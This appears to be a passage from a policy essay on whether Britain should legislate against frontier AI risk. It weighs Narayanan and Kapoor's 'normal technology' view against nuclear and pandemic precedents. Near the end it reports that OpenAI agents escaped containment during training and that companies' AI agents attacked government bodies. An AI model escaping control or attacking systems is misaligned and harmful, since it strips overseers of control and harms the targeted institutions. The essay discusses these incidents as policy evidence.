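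On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law and a legal duty to test models before release. He argued that no country could pass such a law alone, and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that officials also fear a new regulator would end the institute's early access to American models. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

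The EU has done what Reynolds says no single country could do, though its market is several times larger than Britain's and companies have more to lose by leaving it. His worry about losing access is reasonable, but it supports the committee's case, since a government cannot rely for public safety on access that companies grant as a favour and might withdraw. Reynolds did not deny the danger. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

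Some MPs have tried to put the risk of extinction from AI on the legislative agenda. One read the 2023 statement on extinction to the Commons, according to Hansard, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted against superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law.

### AI as a normal technology

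In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also criticize p(doom) estimates, give the fullest argument for making policy without assuming that superintelligence is coming. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still call normal. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, as both optimists and pessimists often do.

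Their argument starts with the delay between invention and use. Narayanan, in slides for the World Bank also called *AI as Normal Technology*, uses programming to illustrate the stages in between. Researchers develop a language model, a company builds it into a code editor, individuals start making simple apps with it, and eventually people and organisations change how they work. A test of the model is weak evidence of whether the product is useful, and the later stages depend on human habits and institutions. If these stages take decades, society has time to notice and correct problems.

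The thesis that AI is a normal technology is about how technology affects society, so it could still hold even if AI models rapidly become much better. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they may have misunderstood it.

They also think people can control advanced AI with familiar methods, such as limiting what a system may do, monitoring it and keeping a way to shut it down. A company has commercial reasons not to put an unreliable system in charge of anything important. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

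They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is safer whether its computers fail because of a criminal, a runaway AI agent or a faulty update. Its managers don't need to know the probability of an AI takeover to justify the expense. By contrast, restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power in those companies and could leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. If AI turns out to be normal, such restrictions would have done harm without any benefit.

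The lack of reliable probabilities strengthens this argument. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and worried experts put it at 20%. A law that removed a tenth of the risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.012 percentage points on the sceptics' estimate and by two points on the worried experts' estimate. A minister would have to choose between these figures by deciding which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

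Describing AI as an existential threat can also lead governments to believe their survival is at stake, which may make them more secretive and more determined to get ahead of their rivals. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a Colombian journal, argues that ordinary risk management leads to more lasting cooperation than treating AI as a security threat. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* makes the familiar objection about distraction, and its author also finds it suspicious that AI executives advertise the dangers of their technology when the nuclear industry has always played down its own.

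The argument from priorities is even stronger for poorer countries. A ministry with a handful of AI specialists cannot influence how an American company trains its next model, but it can check whether a medical system works for its own population or whether a lender's software turns people away unfairly. Each specialist who works on a remote danger is unavailable for problems the government could solve.

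The normal technology argument does not justify ignoring AI altogether. A legal scholar notes in a Jotwell review that it does not weaken the case for laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also take catastrophic risks seriously enough to plan for them. Their reasoning supports leaving superintelligence out of a law, but it does not excuse a government that has neither a safety law nor a plan for resilience.

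### Planning for unlikely disasters

Supporters of stronger language reply that governments already prepare for disasters that may never happen. *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, by lovkush, records a House of Lords debate in which a speaker argued that even a 1% risk of existential catastrophe "would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry".

Comparing a 1% risk with nuclear safety standards requires a time period. International safety guidance for existing nuclear reactors sets a target of less than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation. A 1% risk spread evenly over a century is about one in 10,000 a year, which is roughly the frequency of core damage the nuclear industry accepts for each reactor. The industry would not accept that frequency for an accident that killed everyone. Regulators set stricter targets for accidents that release large amounts of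 radiation, and by the same logic the target for extinction should be far stricter still.

Nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence as engineers do for a reactor, but the nuclear comparison also concerns who has to provide the evidence. An operator has to show that a reactor is safe before switching it on, even if critics can't prove that it will melt down, so missing data would count against the operator. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, those who want restrictions have to provide the evidence.

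Pandemics are a weaker precedent for acting on a low probability. Britain's 2023 *National Risk Register* put the chance of a pandemic within five years at 5% to 25%, and people have lived through several. The same register listed AI among long-term "chronic" risks, which it did not score. Pandemic planning is a better example of what governments can do cheaply. They can monitor diseases, store equipment and rehearse their response without knowing when the next outbreak will come. Incident reporting and emergency planning for AI would be similar.

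In *AI is not normal technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's impact may arrive gradually at first but thinks it does not follow that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. She still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, partly because she wants Western countries to keep control of the technology. Someone can therefore reject Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as normal technology without supporting a pause.

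The incidents of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. Breese cites reports that American companies' AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. But ordinary rules could address the basic cybersecurity lapses that contributed to the escapes at OpenAI. Britain's plans to protect hospitals and collect reports of near misses are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend.

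But slow adoption offered no protection against OpenAI's agents, because they escaped during training and testing, before any customer had adopted them. The company also had strong commercial reasons to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that companies will learn from such limited damage, but Growiec and Prettner would reply that people might not get a second chance with a more powerful system.
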